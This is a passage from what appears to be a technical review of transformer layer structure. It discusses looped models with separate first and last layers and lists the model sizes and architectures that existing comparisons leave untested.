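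Other models divide the stack differently. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) converts Qwen2.5-0.5B into a looped model with six separate layers at each end and twelve in the loop. Looped-Qwen3, one of the models in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), has 15 separate layers at the start, 17 at the end and four in the loop. The separate layers make up half of the distinct layers in the first model and nearly nine tenths in the second. We can't tell from the success of these designs where the first or last stage of an ordinary model begins.

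The layers of a looped model can take on different roles even when the model has no separate first and last layers outside the loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined Ouro models, which repeat their whole stack, and found that each repetition goes through stages like those of an ordinary model. Huginn, which has separate first and last layers, showed no such resemblance. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) added such layers to looped models and found that they had a negligible effect on stability.

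These designs give little support to either claim about the first and last layers. A coda consists of ordinary nonlinear layers, and its usefulness doesn't show that a fixed linear map could replace it. A prelude runs its layers in sequence, so each can build on the one before. The loop is also unlike an ensemble of independent members, because each repetition starts from the previous one's result. It is closer to the refinement of a shared estimate that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks.

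### Sizes and kinds of model still untested

The comparisons between models leave out much of what developers now build. The largest model has 27 billion parameters in Gahtan and colleagues' study and 70 billion in Wolfram and Schein's. Wolfram and Schein include Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs, but not much larger mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V3. Neither study covers models with several residual streams. Post-norm is hard to test at larger sizes because Sun and colleagues' post-norm models failed to train at 250 million parameters and above.

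The maps between a shallow and a deep model cover only one pair, from a single family. The training histories cover only the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, so they don't show how later reinforcement learning changes the last layers. Whipp measured how linear the last MLP is in three 12-layer models, and it remains unknown whether that layer becomes more or less linear in larger models.
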